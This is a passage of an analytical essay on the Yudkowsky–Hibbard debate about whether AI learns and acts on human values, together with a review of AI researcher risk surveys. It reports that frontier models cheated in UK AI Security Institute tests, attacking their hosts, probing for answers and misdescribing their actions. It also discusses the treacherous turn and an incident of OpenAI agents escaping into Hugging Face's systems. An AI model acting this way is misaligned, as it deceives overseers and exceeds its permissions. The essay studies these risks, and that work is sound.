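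Legg was right that counting the possible rules does not settle the matter. The count shows that examples alone cannot single out the intended rule, but not which rule a real learner would adopt. If capable learners tend to form the same concepts as people, most of the other rules will never cause trouble.

### Did the network ever mistake the weather for tanks?

Yudkowsky's evidence that learners prefer the wrong rule was a story about an army neural network that learned to recognise cloudy days instead of tanks. He admitted that he had never found an original source. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an investigation by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, concludes that it probably never happened.

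Gwern collected versions from 1992 onwards and found that they differ in almost every detail. The tanks are American, Soviet or made of plywood, and the network responds to clouds, shadows, trees or a difference in how someone developed the film. No version leads back to a named project. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart called the story a "legend" in a 1992 article, but Hubert left out that word when he retold it in a book the same year.

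The story may have begun with a question from the computer scientist Edward Fredkin. In 2013 he wrote to Yudkowsky about a meeting in Los Angeles some fifty years earlier, where a speaker described a network that could detect tanks in a picture. Fredkin recalled standing up and saying that the picture with tanks had obviously been taken on a sunny day and the other on a cloudy one, so the network might only have learned to tell bright from dim. Yudkowsky's version reverses the weather. Nobody seems to have checked whether Fredkin was right.

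Gwern suspects that the speaker was describing work by Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall, who looked for tanks in aerial photographs for the US Army. Their group had already studied a way to remove differences in overall brightness, and Kanal recalled that the method worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports. The best-known example of a network that learned the wrong thing may therefore come from a project that succeeded.

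Networks sometimes learn an accidental feature of their training data, and Gwern does not deny it. Programmers now make this mistake less likely by varying the brightness, colour and position of their training images. But even if the story is true, it only weakly supports Yudkowsky's argument. The army's network fails at its task, and its users notice as soon as they try it on new photographs. Yudkowsky feared a machine that would be extremely good at its task, but whose makers would discover what that task was only after they could no longer change it.

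### When the machine recognises smiles correctly

In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky also imagined that Hibbard had completely succeeded in teaching a machine to recognize human smiles. Once it was powerful enough to get smiles without pleasing anyone, it could wire people's faces into permanent smiles and make copies of them. He expected the 2004 design to fail similarly, because a machine whose definition of happiness depended on people's agreement could mass-produce things that resembled people agreeing.

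Yudkowsky thought examples would always leave something out, because they come from a world the machine has not yet changed. He gave the case of Terri Schiavo, an American woman with severe brain damage whose family fought in court over whether to keep her alive. A machine could not learn from pictures of living and dead people in ancient Greece whether ending her life support was murder. No ancient Greek was in her condition, so the people labelling the pictures would never have had to weigh the considerations her case raises.

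Even readers who agreed with Yudkowsky disliked his smiley-face example. One called it among the stupidest he could have chosen, and suggested an AI that makes everyone profoundly content by drugging the water supply. That example is better because the AI recognises happiness exactly as Hibbard hoped, yet most people would still reject the result.

Hibbard eventually accepted this part of the criticism. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), whose title page lists him at both Wisconsin and Yudkowsky's institute, he conceded that his 2001 proposal might cause AI to alter humans so that they express more happiness. One drawing in the book shows a machine that earns its reward by helping a person, then operates on the person's brain so that the reward continues without the help. His concession did not extend to the claim that a machine might mistake a picture for a person.

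His remedy was to change who does the judging. If people in the future rate their own lives, a machine can raise the ratings by altering the people. Hibbard wanted it to predict how people as they are now would rate a future if they could explore it. In simplified notation, the value of a future *F* for *N* people is

*U*(*F*) = (1/*N*) × the sum, over every person *d*, of *u*(*d* now, *d*'s life in *F*),

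where each rating *u* lies between 0 and 1. Suppose that brain surgery would leave everybody rating their lives at 1, while ordinary progress would leave them at 0.8. A machine that relied on those future ratings would choose surgery. If people today would give the surgically altered life 0.05 and the ordinary one 0.75, the new formula makes it choose progress.

To obtain the ratings, one system would watch people and build a model of them, without acting. A separate system would act, and would have the modelled people rate possible futures. Hibbard meant this design to solve what he called a chicken-and-egg problem, in which learning human values takes a powerful AI, but a powerful AI is safe only if it already has those values.

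The formula removes the incentive to operate on people, but values fixed at one time will eventually be out of date, and each time the makers update them, the machine may already have influenced the people it consults. The model of those people will also contain errors, and a machine that searches an enormous number of futures for the highest rating will tend to find ones that the model rates too highly. By then, though, Hibbard was working on much the same problem as Yudkowsky, whose coherent extrapolated volition also starts from a model of present people.

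### Can a machine recognise what people mean?

Hibbard and Yudkowsky were arguing about three questions at once: whether a machine can recognise what people mean, whether that recognition would guide its actions, and whether it would keep its goal as it became more capable. Hibbard's best arguments concern the first question and Yudkowsky's concern the other two, although Yudkowsky did not always separate them from the first.

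Events have favoured Hibbard's view that machines could learn to recognise what people mean. In his 2014 book he argued that people cannot write down their own values. He cited experiments in which men chose the more attractive of two photographs, were secretly given the other one, and readily explained why they had preferred it. He compared learning values to learning language. Translation programs built on experts' rules had worked badly, while programs that learned from large samples of real translations did better, so he expected machines to learn values statistically too. Language models learned to understand human intentions in roughly this way, from an enormous amount of human writing. They understand ordinary requests well, including what people leave unsaid, and can easily explain why a molecular smiley face is not a happy person.

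In one of Yudkowsky's essays, a man wishes for his mother to be out of a burning building, and the wish comes true in a way that kills her. Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, observed that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, did what people intended instead of what they literally asked, and could tell good outcomes from bad about as well as an ordinary person. He argued that programmers would soon be able to use such judgements as the goal for another machine, and that Yudkowsky and his colleagues should therefore think the problem easier than they once did.

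Barnett reported that Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and their colleague Rob Bensinger said critics had misunderstood them. They said they had never doubted that an advanced AI would understand human values, and had always thought the hard part was making it care about them. Barnett agreed that they had expected AI to understand. But he maintained that they had also expected it to be hard to specify values, meaning to produce something that people could consult and a machine could use as its goal. As evidence, he cited a talk in which Soares compared AI to the enchanted broom in the film *Fantasia*. Mickey Mouse tells the broom to fill a cauldron, and it floods the room because the instruction leaves out everything else he cares about.

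The dispute with Hibbard supports both readings. In 2006 Yudkowsky granted that a superintelligence could easily tell a smiley face from a person, but argued that this would not help, because he predicted that it would not care about the difference. But *Magical Categories* also describes the real problem of friendly AI as "one of communication", and says that solving it would require going beyond learning from examples that people label. This second prediction, about specifying values, now looks too pessimistic for everyday cases, so Barnett is right that more has changed than Yudkowsky's side acknowledged.

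It also matters when a machine learns to understand people. Bensinger conceded that he and Yudkowsky had not expected AI to handle language so well before it matched humans in general scientific ability. In 2010 someone remarked that controlling the Earth's destiny was only modestly harder than understanding an English sentence, and Yudkowsky replied "Well said". If that had been true, machines would have understood people too late for their makers to use that understanding, but in fact they did so while their makers could still correct them.

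One objection to Barnett is that the difficulty was always in finding a standard that remains good when a powerful machine searches for whatever scores highest on it, rather than in knowing to call an ambulance for a woman in labour. A model that judges a thousand ordinary outcomes correctly may misjudge a strange one, and such a search would tend to find that one. GPT-4's good answers are therefore stronger evidence that it would make a good adviser than that its judgments would make a good goal for such a machine.

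### Does it act on what it recognises?

Tests of cheating provide the most direct evidence that a model can understand a task and still do something else. In 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute examined how models behave in cybersecurity tests that require them to find a hidden piece of text while staying within set limits. It defined cheating as taking any shortcut that lay outside the task or broke an explicit rule. Every model it tested for this behaviour tried to cheat. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports rates over 475 runs per model, including 14.1 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, 12.6 per cent for its GPT-5.6 Sol and 9.1 per cent for Anthropic's Claude 4.7 Opus. Models searched the internet for solutions, attacked the system hosting them, and probed the test software for the answers.

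A model that looks up the answer passes the test without doing what the testers wanted, much as the tiny faces satisfy Hibbard's recogniser. But some of these models may have misunderstood the rules. When the institute asked them about their attempts to cheat, they did not always admit them, and they described their actions as wrong less than half the time. They often said the actions were allowed, which the institute thought might be a genuine misunderstanding. Only cases where a model knew a step was forbidden and took it anyway count against the hope that if a machine recognises what its makers want, it will do it.

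The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* quotes the institute as saying that cheating depends substantially on how a company trains its model, "and not just raw capability". Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that the gap between training and reality had deep solutions but could not be patched. If training makes that much difference, patches may achieve a good deal, at least in the kinds of situation that testers have thought of. But they have not yet stopped the cheating. At Claude 4.7 Opus's rate of 9.1 per cent, agents doing a million tasks a day would cheat 91,000 times, though they may cheat less often in ordinary work than in a cybersecurity test.

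A better test would separate misunderstanding from indifference. Before each task, researchers could describe the available shortcut to a fresh copy of the model and ask whether the user would accept it. They would then give the task to another copy and count only the runs where the first copy had called the shortcut unacceptable. If cheating almost disappeared from those runs, the model would be cheating mainly because it failed to recognize what the user wanted, and Hibbard's approach of improving that recognition would be sound. If cheating stayed common, better understanding would not be enough. Researchers could also alter the model's internal representation of what the user wants. If its actions do not change to match, something else is guiding them.

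### Would the goal survive greater ability?

The cheating rates that The Next Web reports show no steady trend across successive OpenAI models. GPT-5.5 cheated in 11.4 per cent of runs, less often than GPT-5.4 before it and slightly less often than GPT-5.6 Sol after it. With 475 runs per model, differences of this size could be chance, so the figures are not evidence that models cheat more or less as they become more capable.

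The figures also come from models that their makers could still correct or withdraw. Yudkowsky's argument is about a machine its makers can no longer control, and no released model has been in that position.

A machine's early good behaviour may be a pretence, as in Bostrom's treacherous turn. One reader of *Magical Categories* observed that a young machine could get very few smiles by pleasing its programmers compared with the number it could manufacture later. If the machine understood this, it would behave well mainly to stop the programmers from changing its goal.

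In 2006 Hibbard wrote that he did not think perpetual friendliness could be proved, and that making it more likely was about the best anyone could do. His 2014 book proposed estimating the probability of failure and minimising it. He also said he would have intervened if anyone had tried to build a superintelligence from his 2001 article, though he saw no chance of that.

Other readers of *Magical Categories* argued about whether a machine's moral reasoning would improve as it became more capable. One thought it would, unless its designers sealed its goal off from the rest of its mind. Another replied that a machine free to revise its goal would replace it with one that is easy to satisfy, such as increasing a counter. The first reader answered that such a machine would be useless rather than deadly. This overlooks Omohundro's point that a machine with a trivial goal may still seek resources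 and try to avoid being switched off.

Researchers can study the problem safely by giving models new options that are harmless. They could train a series of increasingly capable models in the same way, in settings where the score can't be tampered with, and then make tampering possible without announcing it. Before each trial, they would record how often they expected the model to tamper. If models kept to the intended task through many unfamiliar options, and did so more reliably as they became more capable, Hibbard's confidence would be much better founded. If each new option led to a new form of cheating that lasted until someone trained it away, Yudkowsky's expectation would be the better guide to situations where researchers get only one attempt. The researchers would also have to ensure that the models could not tell a trial from ordinary use.

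Counting failures also has limits. If a model does not cheat in any of *n* independent runs, researchers can be about 95 per cent confident that its true rate of cheating is below 3/*n*. A thousand clean runs are therefore consistent with a rate of 0.3 per cent, and ruling out a rate above one in a million would take three million runs. Even then, the result applies only to situations like those tested. To extend it to a machine that could overpower its makers, researchers would need a theory of how training produces goals that is as reliable as Fermi's theory of his nuclear piles.

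## Whether AI researchers have underrated the danger: panels, interviews and surveys

Because nobody has such a theory, people often ask AI researchers how dangerous AI is. Yudkowsky expected their answers to be too reassuring. He claimed that researchers thought the danger was small or had hardly considered it, and that they were wrong. Surveys can show what researchers believe, but not whether they are right, because there is no outcome yet to check their answers against and even several thousand researchers can make the same mistake.

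### Before the large surveys

Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher who in 2008 was president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, set up a panel of established researchers on long-term AI futures. It met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where biologists had agreed on rules for genetic engineering in 1975. That August, Horvitz and his co-chair, Bart Selman, published an interim report that recorded "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion and about people losing control of intelligent systems on a large scale. The panel suggested telling the public that such outcomes were unlikely. It also wanted more research on verifying the behaviour of complex systems, and some members wanted a more precise definition of an intelligence explosion.

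By 2009, some leading researchers had discussed the danger and dismissed it. Outsiders can't easily judge whether they had good reasons, because the report gives their conclusion without an argument they could check. Yudkowsky had complained in 2006 that the field had produced no technical analysis of the question, and the panel did not produce one either.

The standard university textbook on AI, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, also covered the danger. Its 2003 edition listed the end of the human race among AI's possible effects. The next edition, published at the end of 2009, summarised Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter and presented friendly AI as a problem of designing checks and balances that keep a system's goals friendly as it learns and changes. The discussion takes up a few pages near the end of a book of more than a thousand. Still, Norvig,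 whom Yudkowsky had used as his standard of an able researcher, knew the argument and thought it worth teaching.

In 2011 and 2012 Alexander Kruel, a LessWrong reader who often criticised the Singularity Institute, emailed questions to AI researchers and posted their replies. He asked when they expected human-level AI, how likely badly designed AI was to cause human extinction, and whether people were sufficiently aware of the risk. Nils Nilsson of Stanford, one of the field's senior figures, put the chance of extinction this century at 0.01 per cent. Shane Legg thought the chance within about a year of human-level AI might be 5 per cent or 50 per cent, and said nobody had a good estimate. His lower figure is 500 times Nilsson's, though the two estimates cover different periods. Legg also ranked AI as the greatest risk of the century.

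In a 2012 paper, the roboticist Benjamin Kuipers of the University of Michigan wrote that the risk of intelligent robots taking over was very small. He was more concerned about corporations, which he considered artificial agents that already share the world with people.

Horvitz chose the members of his panel and Kruel chose whom to write to, so their work shows that prominent researchers had considered the danger and that many dismissed it, but not how common these opinions were among AI researchers.

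### How likely researchers think a catastrophe is

For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom polled four groups in 2012 and 2013: people who had attended a conference on the philosophy of AI, people who had attended conferences on general AI, members of the Greek AI society, and the 100 most-cited AI authors. Of the 549 people they invited, 170 (31 per cent) replied. The median respondent gave AI an even chance of reaching roughly human ability by a date between 2040 and 2050.

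Müller and Bostrom also asked about the long-run effect on humanity. On average, respondents gave an 18 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, which the questionnaire described as an existential catastrophe. The average was 24 per cent among people from the general AI conferences and 8 per cent among the most-cited authors, of whom only 29 replied. The overall figure therefore depends heavily on whom the pollsters counted as experts.

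The largest series of polls comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the October 2023 round. The researchers invited about 20,000 people who had published in six leading AI journals and conferences the year before, and 2,778 took part, a response rate of 15 per cent. Each participant answered one of three versions of a question about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

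| What might cause it | Replies | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very high figures. The middle row, on losing control of AI, has the highest median. This is a reason for caution about the method, because losing control is only one way AI could destroy humanity and can't be more likely than all the ways together. Naming a cause probably made disaster easier to imagine, an effect Yudkowsky had described in his chapter on biases.

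About 68 per cent of respondents thought good outcomes from AI that outperforms people at every task were more likely than bad ones. But 48 per cent of these optimists gave at least a 5 per cent chance to an extremely bad outcome. In a related question, a majority of respondents thought that public concern about future AI came largely or almost entirely from misunderstandings of AI research.

Grace and colleagues also asked about two of the disputes that Yudkowsky began. They defined an intelligence explosion as a feedback loop that makes technological progress more than ten times faster in less than five years. The median respondent thought the argument for one had about an even chance of being broadly correct, but gave a 20 per cent chance of explosive progress within two years of AI outperforming people at everything. Eighty-two per cent of respondents thought that some leading AI systems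 in 2043 would probably find unexpected ways to achieve goals. Taking actions to gain power was the only one of eleven possible traits that the median respondent thought less likely than not. Researchers were closer to Yudkowsky on machines that satisfy a goal in unintended ways than on machines that seek power.

Respondents also read a summary of Stuart Russell's argument that an advanced AI will give people what they ask for instead of what they want. About 54 per cent called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57 per cent thought it harder than other problems in AI. But they did not generally think it was more valuable to work on today than other problems.

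Since 85 per cent of the people invited did not take part, the result could be misleading if worried researchers were more likely to reply. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, answers this objection in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The invitation offered payment and described the topic as the future of AI progress, without mentioning risk. Of the people who answered any question, 95 per cent reached the end. Only 10 per cent said they were particularly interested in the effects of smarter-than-human machines. Among those who had thought about the subject little or very little, the median was still 5 per cent.

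This is good evidence that the result did not come from a few people who were already very worried, but it cannot rule out every difference between people who answer surveys and people who ignore them. The figures also depend on how well people can put a number on something so uncertain. Grace and colleagues cite a study in which college graduates estimated the risk as nearly a million times lower when the question included examples of rare events, such as being killed by lightning. Grace doubts that the 5 per cent is an error of this kind, since someone who meant one in a million would have entered 0 or 1 per cent.

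The median for an extremely bad outcome was also 5 per cent in 2016 and 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. A typical AI researcher thus gave AI a chance of destroying humanity that most people would find unacceptable in an aeroplane, at a time when hardly anyone was saying so in public. Grace ran a fourth round in 2024, but in October 2025 AI Impacts still described its results as "coming soon", and the newest published figures in the series are still from 2023.

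### What worries them most

A larger survey seems to point the other way. For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues invited 99,516 people who had posted AI papers on a preprint server to take part, and analysed 4,260 responses collected in June and July 2024. They asked an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Of the 3,718 people who answered it, 3.4 per cent mentioned existential risk. The most common worry was deliberate misuse by criminals and others, at 10.6 per cent, followed by careless misuse, misinformation and lost jobs.

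O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that most researchers see AI as a normal technology whose problems come mainly from how people use it. Their other results support this. Only 9 per cent of respondents thought the risks of AI outweighed its benefits, compared with 28 per cent of the British public in a separate survey.

But the 3.4 per cent depends on how the team sorted the answers. Another 4.0 per cent worried about alignment and control, meaning whether AI would act as people want. Smaller groups mentioned advanced AI, unspecified safety fears, or people losing power over their lives. Together, these categories come to at most 12 per cent, since one answer could count in up to three of them. That is still a small minority, though larger than the share for any single worry on the list.

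The two surveys are compatible because their questions were different. Suppose 100 researchers all put the chance of extinction at 5 per cent, and all are certain that AI will spread false information. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction would be 5 per cent, but if they were asked for their greatest worry, 97 might name something they can already see happening and three might name extinction.

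The combination is still strange, because a 5 per cent chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 400 million expected deaths, and anyone who ranked dangers by probability times harm would put extinction first. Most researchers evidently don't rank their worries this way. Yudkowsky would say that the disaster is not real to them. The 5 per cent may also have been a guess that people gave out of politeness because they were asked for a number, and their worries may be a better guide to what they believe.

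Each team has criticised the other's survey. O'Donovan and colleagues object that the AI Impacts survey treats researchers as if their expertise let them predict the future, and that a single probability hides how uncertain and varied their opinions are. They also point out that AI Impacts has a particular interest in existential risk, and that its questions leave little room for other accounts of what might go wrong.

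AI Impacts answers that it asks for guesses because every policy on AI depends on guesses about the future. It adds that the replies at least disprove the common claim that nobody who works in AI is worried. It criticises the UCL survey for a response rate of 4 per cent, for reporting no attempt to reduce or measure the bias this might cause, and for leaving out a fifth of the completed questionnaires. O'Donovan and colleagues give a rate of 7.6 per cent, but they count everyone who started the survey. The 4,260 responses they used are 4.3 per cent of the people they invited. They did not pay respondents, and they accept that people interested in such questions were probably more likely to reply.

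AI Impacts has the better method for its own question, mainly because it did more to find out who was missing from its survey. Its figures are the better guide to whether researchers regard extinction as a serious possibility, but the UCL team's are better for learning what researchers think about when they think about harm. The UCL team blurred this difference in an article for the public, UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, whose full title adds the answer "Our survey suggests not". Researchers could be concerned about that threat even if it was not their greatest worry.

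O'Donovan and colleagues also asked whether artificial general intelligence is inevitable, and 51 per cent agreed. Of those who agreed, 5 per cent named existential risk or control as their main worry, compared with 1 per cent of those who disagreed. Those who agreed were also more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. Expecting powerful AI therefore seems to go with both more fear and more enthusiasm. Researchers who do not expect it have little reason for either, and their most common worry may be hype, which 10 per cent of them named.

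### Whether calm researchers know the argument

Yudkowsky's explanation would be more plausible if researchers who dismissed the danger did not know the arguments that it is real. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tested this by surveying 111 people, about 10 per cent of the 1,090 on the mailing list. Most people on the list had published at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Participants rated how well they knew various terms and how much they agreed with nine statements about AI.

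The respondents least familiar with ideas from AI safety were the least concerned. "Instrumental convergence" is the later name for the tendencies that Omohundro called drives. Of the respondents who knew this term well or fairly well, 29 per cent thought future AIs would be tools without goals of their own, compared with 41 per cent of the rest. "Scalable oversight" means ways for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Of the respondents who knew this term, 15 per cent thought people could always turn off an AI that behaved badly, compared with 41 per cent of the rest.

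Field writes in the abstract that only 21 per cent of participants "had heard of" instrumental convergence, which understates how many had heard the term. In the results section, 21 per cent is the share who knew it well or fairly well. The accompanying table shows that 63 per cent had never heard of it or had only heard of it, so the other 37 per cent knew at least a little about it. Coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's proposal, was the least familiar idea, and only 8 per cent knew it well or fairly well.

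Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement. That is possible, but causation could easily run the other way, since people who are worried about AI read about it. The sample also included safety researchers from the fellowship programme in which Field was taking part. They made up only 9 per cent of respondents, but they knew the terms and were much more worried than the others, which would produce some correlation even if there were none among ordinary researchers. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that people overstate catastrophic risks was weak in any case, at −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in that opinion.

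Participants may also have known an idea without knowing its name. About half agreed that advanced AIs would spontaneously develop drives for self-preservation and control, which is close to what instrumental convergence means. Seventy-seven per cent thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, although 43 per cent also thought that people overstate those risks.

Field also ran a small experiment that bears more directly on why participants were calm about the risk. They read one of four short texts, chosen at random, and rated the statements again. One text, by Russell, explained why a machine might not do what people want, and another was a magazine article on AI that mentioned neither general AI nor extinction. Opinions hardly changed, and the differences between the texts were too small to distinguish from chance. If ignorance of the argument were the main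 reason for calm, Russell's text should have made more difference. But only 87 people got past the reading, and it took about five minutes, which is too short for most people to change their view of their own profession.

| Survey | Responses used | What it asked about the danger | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom | 170 of 549 | Chance that the long-run effect is an existential catastrophe | Mean 18% |
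| Grace and colleagues | 2,778 of about 20,000 | Chance of extinction or similar | Median 5% or 10%, depending on wording |
| O’Donovan and colleagues | 4,260 of 99,516 | The one thing that worries them most | 3.4% named existential risk |
| Field | 111 of about 1,090 | Whether people overstate catastrophic risks | 43% agreed that they do |

### What researchers now say in public

Researchers' public statements have changed more than their survey answers. In May 2023 hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement published by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit. It begins, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and compares the risk to pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists most responsible for modern neural networks. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic also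 signed, which Klainerman calls a paradox because they were among those pursuing the technology most aggressively.

The statement surprised many people outside the field, but researchers may not have changed their minds much. When AI Impacts ran its survey five months later, the median probability of extinction was the same as in 2022, and the average chance that respondents gave to an extremely bad outcome had fallen from 14 per cent to 9 per cent. Signing the one-sentence statement did not commit anyone to a probability or a policy. It probably made it easier for researchers to say publicly what many had already said in anonymous surveys.

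*Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter published in July 2026, was signed by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and had 1,386 signatures by September. It warned that AI companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that AI's abilities might then grow too fast for people to understand or control. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately slowing this work, but they did not ask for a slowdown itself. The companies employ many thousands of people, so the letter does not show what most of them think.

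That September Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in protest. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces a post in which Coxon wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that many senior staff speak more mildly to the press than in private. Other researchers supported the warning. Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of people irreversibly losing control of AI in the very near term. Neel Nanda of DeepMind put the chance of human extinction at 10 per cent or more and called it "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

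Nanda's figure made headlines, but it was not unusual by the standards of the 2023 survey, in which between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents, depending on the question, put the chance at 10 per cent or more. Researchers at the leading companies were now giving such figures under their own names, however, and some were now referring to the next few years.

In November 2026, the Axios article *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* reported that many employees of the two companies no longer believed anyone could safely release the companies' strongest internal models. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. "Many" is imprecise, and a reporter is more likely to hear from worried employees than from others. But these employees had seen how the models behaved in internal tests, which no outside survey can ask about.

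Concern may also have spread beyond the companies. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported that more than half of the AI researchers questioned in a new survey that month favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, about 35 per cent of respondents said that slower progress would make them more optimistic about humanity's future, and 38 per cent preferred faster progress. The surveys asked different questions, so the comparison only suggests a shift.

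### Whether the change vindicates Yudkowsky

Yudkowsky's supporters can make a strong case that AI researchers could have taken the danger seriously in 2008 and failed to do so for the sort of reasons he gave. Legg reported that year that most AI researchers he spoke to about safety thought the idea was "nuts". Eighteen years later, chief scientists of AI companies are signing letters about it. They also worry about the mechanism Yudkowsky described, in which AI takes over AI research, as did most of the researchers in the 2025 interviews on self-improvement. Researchers needed no new argument to see this danger, since Good had published the central idea in 1965.

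Researchers also badly overestimated how much time there was. In 2023 the respondents to the AI Impacts survey collectively gave AI an even chance of being able to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, within 27 years. OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026, less than three years later. Many people were unworried because of such estimates. In Field's survey, 42 per cent agreed that artificial general intelligence was too far away to be worth worrying about, and only 27 per cent thought existing methods could produce it.

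Researchers can misjudge when powerful machines will arrive without misjudging how dangerous they will be. If researchers expected such machines in 2060 and they arrive in 2030, the researchers will have had less time to prepare than they thought, but that doesn't show whether the machines will destroy anyone. Yudkowsky's own early forecasts predicted powerful machines too early.

The rival explanation is that researchers have responded sensibly to new evidence. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, writes that self-improvement was an abstract, futuristic idea until recently, but that the abilities of today's AI make it plausible. There is also more concrete evidence of danger. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes how OpenAI's agents escaped their intended environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts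 AI models, after which OpenAI paused parts of its work. A researcher who saw no urgent danger in 2008, when the best programs could barely recognise a cat, and who is alarmed by such an incident now may have judged the evidence correctly both times.

This explanation is convincing about urgency but less so about the neglect of research. Yudkowsky had argued in 2008 that safety work would take years and had to start before dangerous machines existed. If he was right about the time needed, waiting for visible evidence was a mistake even for someone who correctly thought the machines were distant. But waiting did much less harm if, as Goertzel and Legg believed, useful safety research requires real systems to study.

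The change may also reflect who works in AI. Suppose a field has 1,000 researchers, 100 of them worried, and then hires 2,000 more, 800 of them worried. The worried share rises from 10 per cent to 30 per cent although nobody has changed their mind. Something like this has probably happened at the leading companies. DeepMind and Anthropic both had founders who took the danger seriously from the start, and young people who share that concern have applied to work there. There was a similar pattern in Müller and Bostrom's poll, where people who went to conferences on general AI were three times as worried as the most-cited researchers. To the extent that the companies have selected worried people, their alarm does not independently confirm Yudkowsky's argument, just as the calm of an unselected field did not refute it.

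Selection does not explain every case. Hinton and Bengio had been leaders of the field for decades before they signed the 2023 statement, and both said that recent progress had changed their minds. Not everyone has changed their mind, however. Klainerman, a mathematician and not an AI researcher, accepts that many of AI's recent mathematical results are correct, but he says it is irresponsible to predict that general AI will soon kill everyone.

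The evidence supports a narrower claim than Yudkowsky's. Many researchers in the 2000s gave the danger little thought, and most of those who did think about it wrongly expected to have plenty of time. But in surveys since 2016, the typical researcher gave the danger a probability of about 5 per cent, which is not negligible, while working on other problems.

### Asking the same people again

Researchers could separate these explanations by surveying the same people again. AI Impacts has used almost identical questions since 2016, so it could put them again to everyone who took part in 2016, 2022 or 2023 and compare each person's old and new answers. A large rise in concern among people who had been in the field throughout would mean that they had changed their minds. If their answers stayed the same and only newcomers were more worried, the change would be mostly due to new people joining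 the field. The survey would also have to trace people who had left AI, because some may have left out of fear and others because they thought the subject was hype.

Interviewers could ask researchers who have changed their minds what persuaded them and when, to learn whether they responded to new evidence or came late to an old argument. But people remember their reasons badly, so it would be better to ask researchers who are calm today to write down what would alarm them, such as an AI that trains its successor without help or one that resists being switched off. If one of these things happens and they become worried, they were responding to evidence. If they find a new reason to stay calm each time, Yudkowsky's explanation becomes much more plausible. Worried researchers should likewise write down what would reassure them.

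A longer version of Field's reading experiment would also be worth running. Several hundred researchers could spend a few days studying the best arguments from both sides and questioning the people who make them, while a similar group spent the time on an unrelated subject. To find out how much non-response matters, survey researchers could offer a random sample of invitees several times the usual payment. If the extra replies resemble the others, the majority who didn't reply probably think much as the respondents do. Grace has suggested such a test.

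None of this would reveal whether the researchers' estimate of the danger is right, and waiting would not settle it either. Suppose one researcher puts the chance of extinction this century at 5 per cent, another puts it at 50 per cent, and humanity survives. Survival had a 95 per cent chance if the first was right and a 50 per cent chance if the second was, so it favours the lower estimate by only 1.9 to 1. If humanity does not survive, nobody will be left to compare the forecasts. Beforehand, people can at most test the beliefs behind each estimate, such as the belief that people could always switch off a dangerous AI, or that a very capable one would try to stop them.
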